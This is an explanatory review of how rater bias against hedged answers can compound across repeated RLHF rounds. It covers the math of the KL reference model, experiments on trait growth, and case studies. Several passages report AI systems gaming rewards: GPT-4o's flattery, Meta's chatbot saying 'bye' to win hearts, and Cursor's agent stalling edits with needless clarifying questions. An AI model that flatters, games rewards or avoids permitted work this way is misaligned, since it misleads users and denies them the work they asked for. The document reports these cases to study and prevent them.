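
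Fine-tuning on example answers may add to this. An example containing a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining trains the model to state something it has no basis for. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination rates at first and later raised them. In the Mistral comparison, though, the version fine-tuned on examples was better calibrated than the DPO version.

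Benchmarks also reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses beats an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. Developers who use these scores to choose models and training methods will therefore tend to choose models that guess. Kalai and colleagues consider this the main reason confident errors persist through later training, and want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring.

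Their argument is a better explanation for why models rarely say "I don't know" than for why they rarely hedge. A grader who checks only the date gives "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" the full point if the date is right. A benchmark discourages such hedges only if its grader penalizes them, as some AI judges do. Raters and reward models compare whole answers, including the wording, so preference training explains missing hedges more directly.

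Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make probabilities too extreme in the same way as RLHF. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of similar questions and B on the other 40%, and the model can't tell these questions apart. If it answers A with probability p, its average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward is highest when p is 1. The model then always answers A, so its sampled answers agree completely even though it is right only 60% of the time. This incentive would change if the reward also depended on the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, rather than only on its final answer.

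Step-by-step reasoning also upsets calibration, even without reinforcement learning. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many attempts ended in a different one. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones. Poor calibration in a modern reasoning model could therefore come from preference training, from rewards for correct answers, or from the reasoning itself.

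Kalai and colleagues note that preference training methods such as RLHF and DPO have also reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a model can make fewer errors after training and still express the remaining ones with more confidence, as Llama did on most of Leng and colleagues' datasets.

### The argument that the fault is structural

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that models confidently make things up because of how RLHF is designed. DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and "bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. In DeVilling's view, RLHF rewards how satisfying an answer seems, so a model learns to assert things whether or not it has grounds for them. One example is a chatbot that tells a customer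 when a package will arrive without access to shipping records.

This is a philosophical argument and includes no new measurements. Its strongest claim, that truth has no influence on the reward, conflicts with the evidence from raters. In the work by Sharma and colleagues, truthfulness helped predict raters' choices, and crowdworkers usually preferred a correction to an answer that agreed with their mistake. Raters reward the truth when they can recognise it, so the argument is more convincing for claims they can't check, where a true answer and a plausible invention look the same.

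DeVilling also points out that good calibration doesn't guarantee honest wording. A model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right has a calibration error of zero. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader who trusts it will accept 15 errors without any warning.

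## How can a small bias grow from one round of training to the next?

Developers often run several rounds of RLHF, each with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. Whether a constant rater bias accumulates over these rounds depends mainly on the reference model in the KL penalty. If the reference is always the original model, the model ends every round with the same amount of bias. If it is the previous round's model, each round adds more bias.

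### Restarting from the original model

Suppose each round starts from the original model and the KL penalty applies to moving away from it. The ideal solution then multiplies the original odds of a plain answer by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the extra reward for leaving out the hedge. This formula is the same in every round, so if the raters keep the same bias and each reward model learns it correctly, round ten produces the same policy as round one.

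Training usually stops short of the ideal solution, so the starting point matters too. Suppose developers keep the original model as the reference but start each run from the policy the previous run produced. If β is 10, raters prefer plain answers 55 to 45, and 40% of answers are plain at the start, the ideal solution is 83% plain. If each run covers half the remaining distance in log odds, the share of plain answers rises to 65%, 75%, 79% and then 81%. A chart of those four rounds would look like a growing bias, although the share could never pass 83%.

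With a penalty as weak as the one Wolf and colleagues used, the endpoint of training is so extreme that only stopping early limits the drift. Restarting helps in that case because it undoes the drift from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues, who introduced repeated rounds of RLHF, restarted from the same fine-tuned model each time.

### Continuing from the previous model

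Now suppose each round starts from the previous policy and the penalty applies only to moving away from that one. Each round multiplies the latest odds by exp(β × gap), so after k rounds

odds of a plain answer = original odds × exp(k × β × gap)

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that k rounds of training with the same reward give the same policy as one round with k times the optimisation strength. The proof assumes that every round reaches its ideal solution.

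For example, suppose the model is asked questions it can't answer, so raters judge mainly by wording. It states 40% of its guesses plainly and hedges the rest. Raters prefer plain answers 55 to 45, and β is low, at 2, so each round multiplies the odds of a plain answer by (55/45)², or about 1.5.

| Rounds completed | Plain answers, restarting each time | Plain answers, continuing each time |
|---|---|---|
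| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

Five rounds at a β of 2 have the same effect as one round at a β of 10. A stricter penalty in each round therefore slows the drift but does not limit the total drift.

The KL divergence can also make the drift look smaller than it is. In this example, each round's policy differs from the previous one by at most 0.02 nats, and the five divergences add up to less than 0.09, but the divergence between the final policy and the original is 0.40. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the square roots of the divergences nearly add up (the five steps total 0.65, and the square root of the overall divergence is 0.63). Gao and colleagues assumed this kind of addition when they estimated the effect of repeated rounds. In their calculation,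 fresh labels raise the gold score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but leave some over-optimisation unchanged. Neither their calculation nor their experiments include rater bias.

Developers do move the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained to reason step by step, reports periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy, because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats updating the reference as optional. A fixed reference keeps the search near the original model, while an updated one limits the change in each step but lets the total change grow. Both papers concern reasoning tasks, where developers may want the model to move far from the original.

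There is some evidence that resetting the reference model helps in preference training too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and reset the reference model at regular intervals, without retraining the reward model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, as judged by a larger reward model. Resets made no real difference for the largest Qwen model in that experiment.

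Ackermann and colleagues derive the same equivalence between many rounds with resets and one round with a weaker penalty, but in their experiment, weakening the penalty in a single round did not reproduce the benefit of resets. They think resets steer training towards answers that the reward model scores more accurately. The formula is therefore a guide to where repeated training would eventually end, but real runs may get there by different routes or not at all. Either way, resetting the reference to improve summaries also removes the fixed limit on changes in wording.

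Wolf and colleagues describe a compromise in which each round starts from a weighted average of the last round's starting model and its final policy, and this average also serves as the reference. If averaging the models' weights roughly averages their log odds, an even mix halves the movement carried into each new round. In the example above, the share of plain answers would reach 69% after five rounds instead of 83%, but the drift would still have no limit. Always averaging the last policy with the *original* model would limit it. With an even mix, the total drift could never exceed twice that of a single round, and the share of plain answers would settle at 60%.

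### Hedged answers disappear from the comparisons

So far the raters' bias has stayed the same and the reward model has always learned it. Repeated training can also change the data from which it learns. As Shapira and colleagues point out, only mixed pairs, with one plain and one hedged answer, can create a reward gap between the two styles. If a share p of the policy's answers is plain and developers draw two independently, the chance of a mixed pair is

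2 × p × (1 − p)

The share of mixed pairs is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and 2% when p is 0.99. In the example where training continues from the previous model, it falls from 48% at the start to 28% after five rounds and 5% after ten. The formula assumes that p is the same for every question. If the model always hedges on some questions and never on others, there are no mixed pairs, even if it hedges half the time overall.

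The lack of contrast slows further drift. In the ideal solution, the share of plain answers rises by less each round as it nears 100%. Hedges still keep getting rarer, making up 2.6% of answers after ten rounds and about 0.05% after twenty. In practice the drift could stop earlier, because a reward model trained on hardly any mixed pairs is unlikely to learn a penalty for hedging unless it inherits one from the language model it is built on.

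The same lack of contrast makes the drift hard to reverse. Suppose the developers notice the problem when 99% of answers are plain, and hire new raters who prefer hedged answers 55 to 45. Among 1,000 comparisons, only about 20 would pair a plain answer with a hedged one. The standard error of the win rate would be 11 percentage points, too large to detect the new raters' preference. Collecting 10,000 of these mixed pairs would take about 500,000 comparisons, instead of the 20,000 needed when half the answers are plain.

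Once the policy rarely hedges, even a corrected reward model would have few hedged answers to reward. If the policy hedges 1% of the time and samples eight answers to a question, there is a 92% chance that none of them contains a hedge, and training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* shows that updating the reference makes rare high-scoring answers easier to find in later rounds but can't recover an answer whose probability has fallen to zero.

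This arithmetic is certain, but how much it matters in real training is unknown, because none of these papers counts mixed pairs from round to round. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing answers from different models, or by keeping comparisons from earlier rounds, when hedged answers were still common.

### Chosen answers become training data

Restarting from the original model removes earlier drift only if that model is free of it. Developers may fine-tune the next starting model on answers that people liked, or pretrain it on web text that includes such answers. Either step can introduce the bias into the reference model without involving a reward model or KL penalty.

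*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. Its motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In the paper's theory, a model produces K outputs, a person chooses one according to a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs.

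With two outputs, the new share of plain answers is easy to work out. Both answers are plain with probability p², and then the winner must be plain. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the plain answer wins 55% of the time. Adding these gives

new share = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55 = p + 0.1 × p × (1 − p)

Starting from 40%, the share reaches 52% after five rounds, 64% after ten, and 97% after almost forty. Choosing from more answers speeds this up. As the number of answers grows without limit, the effect of t rounds of selection approaches that of RLHF with a β of t, so each round then works like one continuing round with a β of 1.

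Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection raises the average of exp(reward) each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(reward). The average keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward, and eventually only outputs with the highest reward remain. The proof assumes that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly, which real models don't do.

They also tested the loop on small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures and a trained image classifier, standing in for the human chooser, selected 2,500. When the chooser favoured pictures that looked like airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output. In a second test, which is more relevant to hedging, the chooser favoured whichever pictures the classifier was most confident about, with no preference for any class. The classes'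 shares still became more and more unequal, because some classes are easier to recognise. In the same way, raters who select for fluency or brevity could remove hedges without objecting to them.

Adding original data to every round limits the drift. When the original data made up two thirds of the mixture, the picture classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward still rose. With pairwise choices, the theory guarantees that this mixture keeps the KL divergence from the original below 0.69 nats, but a model that hedges half the time could drop almost every hedge and stay within that limit. But for a slight bias, the pairwise formula predicts that the share of plain answers stops rising at 41% if two thirds of each round's data comes from the original model, and at 61% if only a tenth does.

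This result depends on selection. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models repeatedly on their own unselected outputs and found that traits such as sycophancy mostly stayed constant or faded. Researchers have proved that selection makes a bias grow under ideal conditions and have measured that growth in images, but it is an inference that the same happens with hedges.

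### AI judges pass on the bias

When a language model or reward model replaces human raters, it can carry their bias into new labels. Suppose raters chose the unhedged answer 55% of the time when two answers differed only in a hedge, and a model learned to judge answers from their choices. If the model picks at random according to the probabilities it learned, its labels keep the 55 to 45 split. If it always picks the answer with the higher score, it chooses the unhedged one every time. The next reward model trained on those labels would then learn a much stronger preference for unhedged answers than the original raters had.

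Hiring better raters for later rounds wouldn't help if the judge still produced most of the labels. The judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Roe and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that training language models on their own outputs increased their bias towards their own writing.

Existing experiments measure only part of this process. Tests by Fein and colleagues and the EMBER benchmark showed that several AI judges and reward models penalise stock hedges. But those tests examined each judge once and did not follow a bias from one generation of judges to the next. The step from a slight preference to a uniform one follows from how a judge chooses, but steady growth over several generations is a conjecture.

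Theory is more developed for the extreme case in which a model judges itself. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the ideal solution raises each probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results, so the log odds between any two answers grow by a factor of 1 + β in each round. If an answer had only one plain and one hedged version and β were 1, a plain version that started with a 55% share would reach 99.8% in five rounds, while one that started at 45% would fall to 0.2%.

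Fu and colleagues present a more positive result, in which a poor starting model's influence on the error fades exponentially over the rounds because the model becomes more consistent. However, in their analysis of a single round, a model fails when it gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half, so a model can avoid failure by being consistently wrong. In the exact solution, the winning answer also still depends on which answer was more likely at the start. Most AI judges learn partly from human labels and don't simply reward probable text, so other training may counteract the tendency this theory describes.

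### Raters and users may get used to the style

The raters themselves may change. People who read plain, confident answers every day could come to see hedging as a flaw, and they would then favor confident wording more strongly in later comparisons than in their first ones.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a related loop between people's beliefs and a model that learns from them. In the mathematical version of this loop, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports an estimate to an AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice and report a more certain belief, which the AI passes on again.

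With N − 1 people and one AI, the group settles on a false value whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it goes round the loop. If this factor is above 1, old evidence outweighs the new measurements, so early errors never fade. With 100 people, weights of slightly more than 0.1 each are enough for this to happen. But people may give less weight to each opinion in a large group, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, and fact-checking also counteracts the loop.

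The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" about four contested topics from Reddit. The authority's only information was the agents' stated views. The agents converged near one end of the scale or the other. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 actual users and ChatGPT models, to measure how varied the users' messages were on moral, political and religious matters. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Overall, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six estimates of the effect were negative,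 but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence because something else could have changed at the same dates.

False agreement is proved within the mathematical model, and the evidence for a loss of variety in user messages is tentative. Neither result concerns a taste for confident wording, and the idea that raters' standards shift in a similar way remains a conjecture. Users who keep meeting confident errors might instead come to value hedges more, because in the research that Ulmer and colleagues survey, confident speakers lost credibility once people found out they were wrong.

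If raters do get used to plain answers, restarting from the original model no longer keeps the share of plain answers constant. In the earlier example, restarting with a β of 2 held that share at 50% because raters always preferred plain answers 55 to 45. If that preference grew to 65 to 35, the same restart would raise the share to 70%.

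## What happened when the loop was run repeatedly?

In experiments with repeated training, whether biases grew depended on how the training was done. Errors in the reward model shrank when researchers collected fresh comparisons in every round, and most traits faded or held steady when models learned from their own outputs. But traits grew reliably under preference training that always favoured the newest model's answers and always continued from that model. None of these experiments tracked hedging, so they are only indirect evidence about confident wording.

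### Fresh comparisons make the reward model more accurate

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for testing such methods. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. Instead of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model chose between the two answers. They then trained a new reward model on these choices and tuned the policy against it. They repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds.

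In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once training had pushed its KL divergence from the starting model past about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model and the gold model remained in every version.

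Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. It gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce over-optimisation. But quantity can't fully explain the improvement, because reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Their training data included the kinds of answers an optimised policy produces, which the first reward model's data lacked.

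Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. With the smaller reward models, this was no better than using the latest one alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or using the lowest score that any model gave worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, which left later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a weighted average of earlier models gave steady improvement on average. The runs that had gone most wrong still did not recover, so a better reward model in round three is evidently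 not enough to undo the damage from round two.

These results concern errors in the reward model. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the study treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it can't show what happens when the raters themselves are biased. Researchers could test this with a small change to the design. They would subtract a fixed amount from the gold model's score for every hedged answer when producing the labels, then use the unaltered scores to judge the results.

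### When planted traits grow

Roe and colleagues studied traits rather than reward-model errors. They trained models to show one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy and misanthropy, and then trained a series of models on their predecessors' outputs. GPT-4o-mini used each model's answers to 12 questions to score how strongly it showed its trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

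| Training in each cycle | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | Initial model | Mostly held steady or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Previous model | No significant growth |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly held steady |
| DPO | Previous model | Two grew strongly, one moderately and one barely |

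Traits grew reliably only when the researchers both continued from the previous model and used preference training. When they continued from the previous model but used documents instead, no trait grew.

The rare cases of growth under ordinary fine-tuning were fragile. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when that model had learned from 26. The researchers repeated several of these cases with new random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the first model with the trait, and in only one of 170 when they retrained that model as well.

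The figure of one in 170 probably overstates how fragile the process is. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43 recurrences, so growth was fairly repeatable for that trait and rare for the others. The retrained models also often failed to acquire the trait at all, so it could not grow.

In the DPO experiments, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one always came from the initial model. A rater with this preference would choose the newer model's answer 100 times in 100, whereas the measured bias against hedges is closer to 55 in 100. Roe and colleagues chose this setup to represent users who come to like whatever the latest model does. The experiments show the effect of such a preference but don't test whether users have it.

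The design also prevented the slowdown that would otherwise come as mixed pairs became scarcer, because the initial model supplied a contrasting answer in every cycle. But growth didn't depend entirely on using the initial model, because superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back.

In the early cycles, the trait scores were very close to the initial model's, but the trait later grew rapidly. A consistent preference can evidently amplify a difference between two models that is too small for a judge to measure. Under ordinary fine-tuning, models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one produced strings of emojis. Under DPO, the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. A developer who monitored only general quality could miss the trait's growth.

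Restarting DPO from the initial model in each cycle mostly stopped the trait's growth. The trait still grew when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset in each cycle, but it stopped growing after the second cycle. This fits the theory that a fixed reference model gives repeated training a fixed endpoint. However, the researchers always used the starting model as the reference model too, so the experiment can't show whether restarting or the fixed reference model made the difference.

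These experiments were also small. The DPO runs used a model with 4 billion parameters and mostly between 40 and 160 comparisons per cycle. None of the traits resembled confident phrasing. In their advice to developers, Roe and colleagues mention hedging as something graders might reward too much. The preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest the opposite, a bias against hedging, but a developer who tracks hedging would notice a change in either direction.

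### A trait that only accompanies good answers

Raters can strengthen a trait they don't care about if it tends to appear in better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds of RLHF on a model whose better answers tended to share an irrelevant trait. After each round, the best model so far answered 2,560 new prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model, and restarted policy training from the initial model.

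In the first three rounds, training spread the trait to nearly every answer. Growth slowed in the fourth round and largely stopped in the fifth. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to the new comparisons, in which the winner and the loser usually both had the trait, so it predicted the winner less often in the pooled data.

The recovery came with slower improvement in answer quality in the fifth round, so the last reward model had not simply learned to distinguish quality from the trait.

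Part of the penalty for hedging could behave like this, if the reward model marks down hedges because they accompany errors it can't detect. Comparisons between two plain answers, one right and one wrong, might teach it to detect errors directly, but wouldn't show whether raters dislike hedges. If they do, the older mixed pairs in the pool will still favour plain answers, and more rounds won't remove that preference. Hahm and colleagues also leave open whether ordinary training produces the effect they studied, since they set up the link between trait and quality themselves.

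### The GPT-4o update

The best-known public case of user feedback changing a model's manner is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The problem was flattery rather than confident wording, and it involved a single update rather than many rounds. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

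The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a moderate change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the users' ratings score it 0.7 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.1 points overall. If its weight falls to 60%, flattery gains 0.1 points. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 (β = 10, since β here is the inverse of the coefficient), the ideal solution changes from dividing the odds of flattery by exp(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, to multiplying them by 2.7.

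OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

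The trial with users couldn't have caught this kind of problem, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. People who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also prefer the more flattering model in a trial. Restarting didn't prevent the problem either. OpenAI says that each GPT-4o update involved new post-training, which begins from a pre-trained base model. This removes drift from earlier rounds, but it can't correct a bias in the new reward.

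OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Neither account includes measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or a test of each change separately. The explanation is plausible but rests on OpenAI's own judgement.

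### What other companies have disclosed about live feedback

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) published figures for a similar reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, called a "love reaction". They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a different weight in each, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them with live users.

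| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After a single round of training with the larger weight, the model used the word nearly four times as often. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

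Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. But Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. A reward model can therefore predict approval very well without rewarding the policy for accuracy.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a loop that ran much longer. They built 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, aiming to increase engagement rather than accuracy. Training started from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint each time, but habits could still pass from one version to the next because the fine-tuning data included high-scoring answers that recent models had written to users' messages.

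Of the eight versions that Meta released publicly, all but version 12 raised engagement in week-long trials. The reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live trial, the number of people who engaged barely changed, and those who did used the model 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised the reward. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

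This rule helps against reward-model error, but it would probably miss a slight rater bias. In the earlier worked example, training more than doubled the number of errors the model stated as plain fact, yet raters preferred the new model only 51.4% of the time. That is far below 65% and would look like modest, healthy progress.

The coding company Cursor runs a faster loop. It turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Each cycle adjusts the current model instead of starting over, much like the DPO setup in which traits grew. One advantage is that users can find out whether the work was any good, whereas a rater usually judges an answer on first impressions. For example, Cursor measures whether the agent's edits stay in the code.

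The reward still had a loophole because it didn't penalize the agent for code it hadn't written. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In this case, training had made the agent too cautious rather than too confident. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such problems easier to notice, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. A confident factual error is less likely to prompt a complaint, since the user may never discover it.

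### A habit that grew over several model generations

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small bias that grew from one model to the next. It began with a reward designed to encourage a playful style in Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later checked, the reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem.

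After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses.

The habit also spread beyond that personality. As mentions of goblins increased during training in answers given with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the instructions. Answers containing the words then entered the fine-tuning data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but training of GPT-5.5 had already begun. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

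This bias came from a designed reward, not human raters, and goblins are easier to notice than missing hedges. But the case shows how a slight preference can pass from one model to the next through reused answers, as in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the growth came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself.

### How to design repeated rounds

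The evidence favours restarting each round from a model with no preference training. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, this avoided damage that later rounds couldn't repair, and in Roe and colleagues' experiments, it mostly stopped traits from growing. Developers still need to check any example answers written by earlier models, since these can bring the bias back. Restarting also gives up some of the gains from further training. If rater bias is constant, restarting only keeps its effect at the level one round produces, which may already be too high.

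Keeping the original model as the reference is safer for the same reason. Developers who still want to update the reference can compromise by using a moving average of the initial checkpoint and later ones, as in Meta's character model. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another, which caps the total drift even when the reference moves.

Pooling comparisons has a drawback that the experiments with a gold model couldn't reveal. In the previous section's example, training continues from the last model and raters prefer plain answers 55 to 45. Only about 7% of the comparisons collected for the tenth round would pair a plain answer with a hedged one, compared with about 31% of the comparisons from all ten rounds. Pooling therefore keeps more of the contrast from which a reward model can learn the raters' bias against hedging.

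It also preserves the old raters' choices. If the developers hired unbiased raters for the eleventh round and collected as many comparisons as in each earlier round, the new raters would label fewer than 2% of the mixed pairs in the pool. Plain answers would still win 54.9% of all the mixed pairs. Asking the new raters to judge the old mixed pairs again would help far more than adding new comparisons.

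Checks between rounds need to measure something other than approval. Nie and colleagues track features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in chosen and rejected answers, and in the model's output after each training stage. Developers could also track hedges by asking the model a fixed set of questions with known answers and counting the hedges separately for right and wrong answers. It is a warning sign if the model hedges less when it is wrong, though less hedging on right answers may be an improvement.

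Teams should compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor. Suppose a model hedges 25% of its wrong answers, and each round cuts the odds of a hedge by a sixth. After one round, it hedges about 22%. With 500 wrong answers from each model, that drop is only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. After five rounds, it hedges about 12%, a drop of more than five standard errors from the original. A team that only compared each model with its predecessor could approve every round without seeing a clear change.

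A check also has to be able to stop a release. Before the GPT-4o launch, some testers noticed something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked the model.

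## Can the labels and the reward model be corrected?

A small edit to a reward model can remove most of its measured penalty for hedging, and developers can also train it to favour lower confidence scores on worse answers. It is harder to make a language model hedge where it makes mistakes, because some person or program has to know which answers are wrong, and that is already difficult for the raters.

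### Better information for raters

Giving raters a correct answer to compare against probably helps them most. In the EMBER tests, people who had a reference answer judged hedged and plain answers equally accurately. Letting raters look things up seems to help less, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to do so and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. However, reference answers are expensive, and many prompts don't have one.

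Developers could also collect separate scores for correctness and style, so that factual errors count for more than they do in an overall quality score. This is only useful if raters really check the facts. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked errors separately, and assertive wording still misled them. The workers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals). The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators would help somewhat.

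Developers could combine these ideas by deleting hedges before raters compare the answers' quality and having a fact-checker decide whether each answer needed a hedge. This procedure is inferred from the results above and has not been tested.

*MetaFaith* (2025) asked raters about uncertainty directly. For 120 pairings of a question and a model, three graduate students who work with language models compared three answers from a basic prompt that asked for uncertainty with three from a prompt designed to improve how the model expressed it. They chose the set that conveyed the model's confidence in a more helpful, reliable and informative way. Seeing three answers lets a rater notice when a model's answers to the same question differ. But a model can repeat the same wrong answer, and these raters, unlike most people who label preference data, knew the purpose of the study.

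The choice of raters may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who didn't write the prompt would reward agreement less, because they are less likely to share the user's mistake. It is less clear that they would be fairer to hedged answers, since people can dislike expressions of doubt whatever they believe about the subject.

### Auditing the raters

Another approach is to find and remove unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared ratings the same person gave to similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100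 on three occasions.

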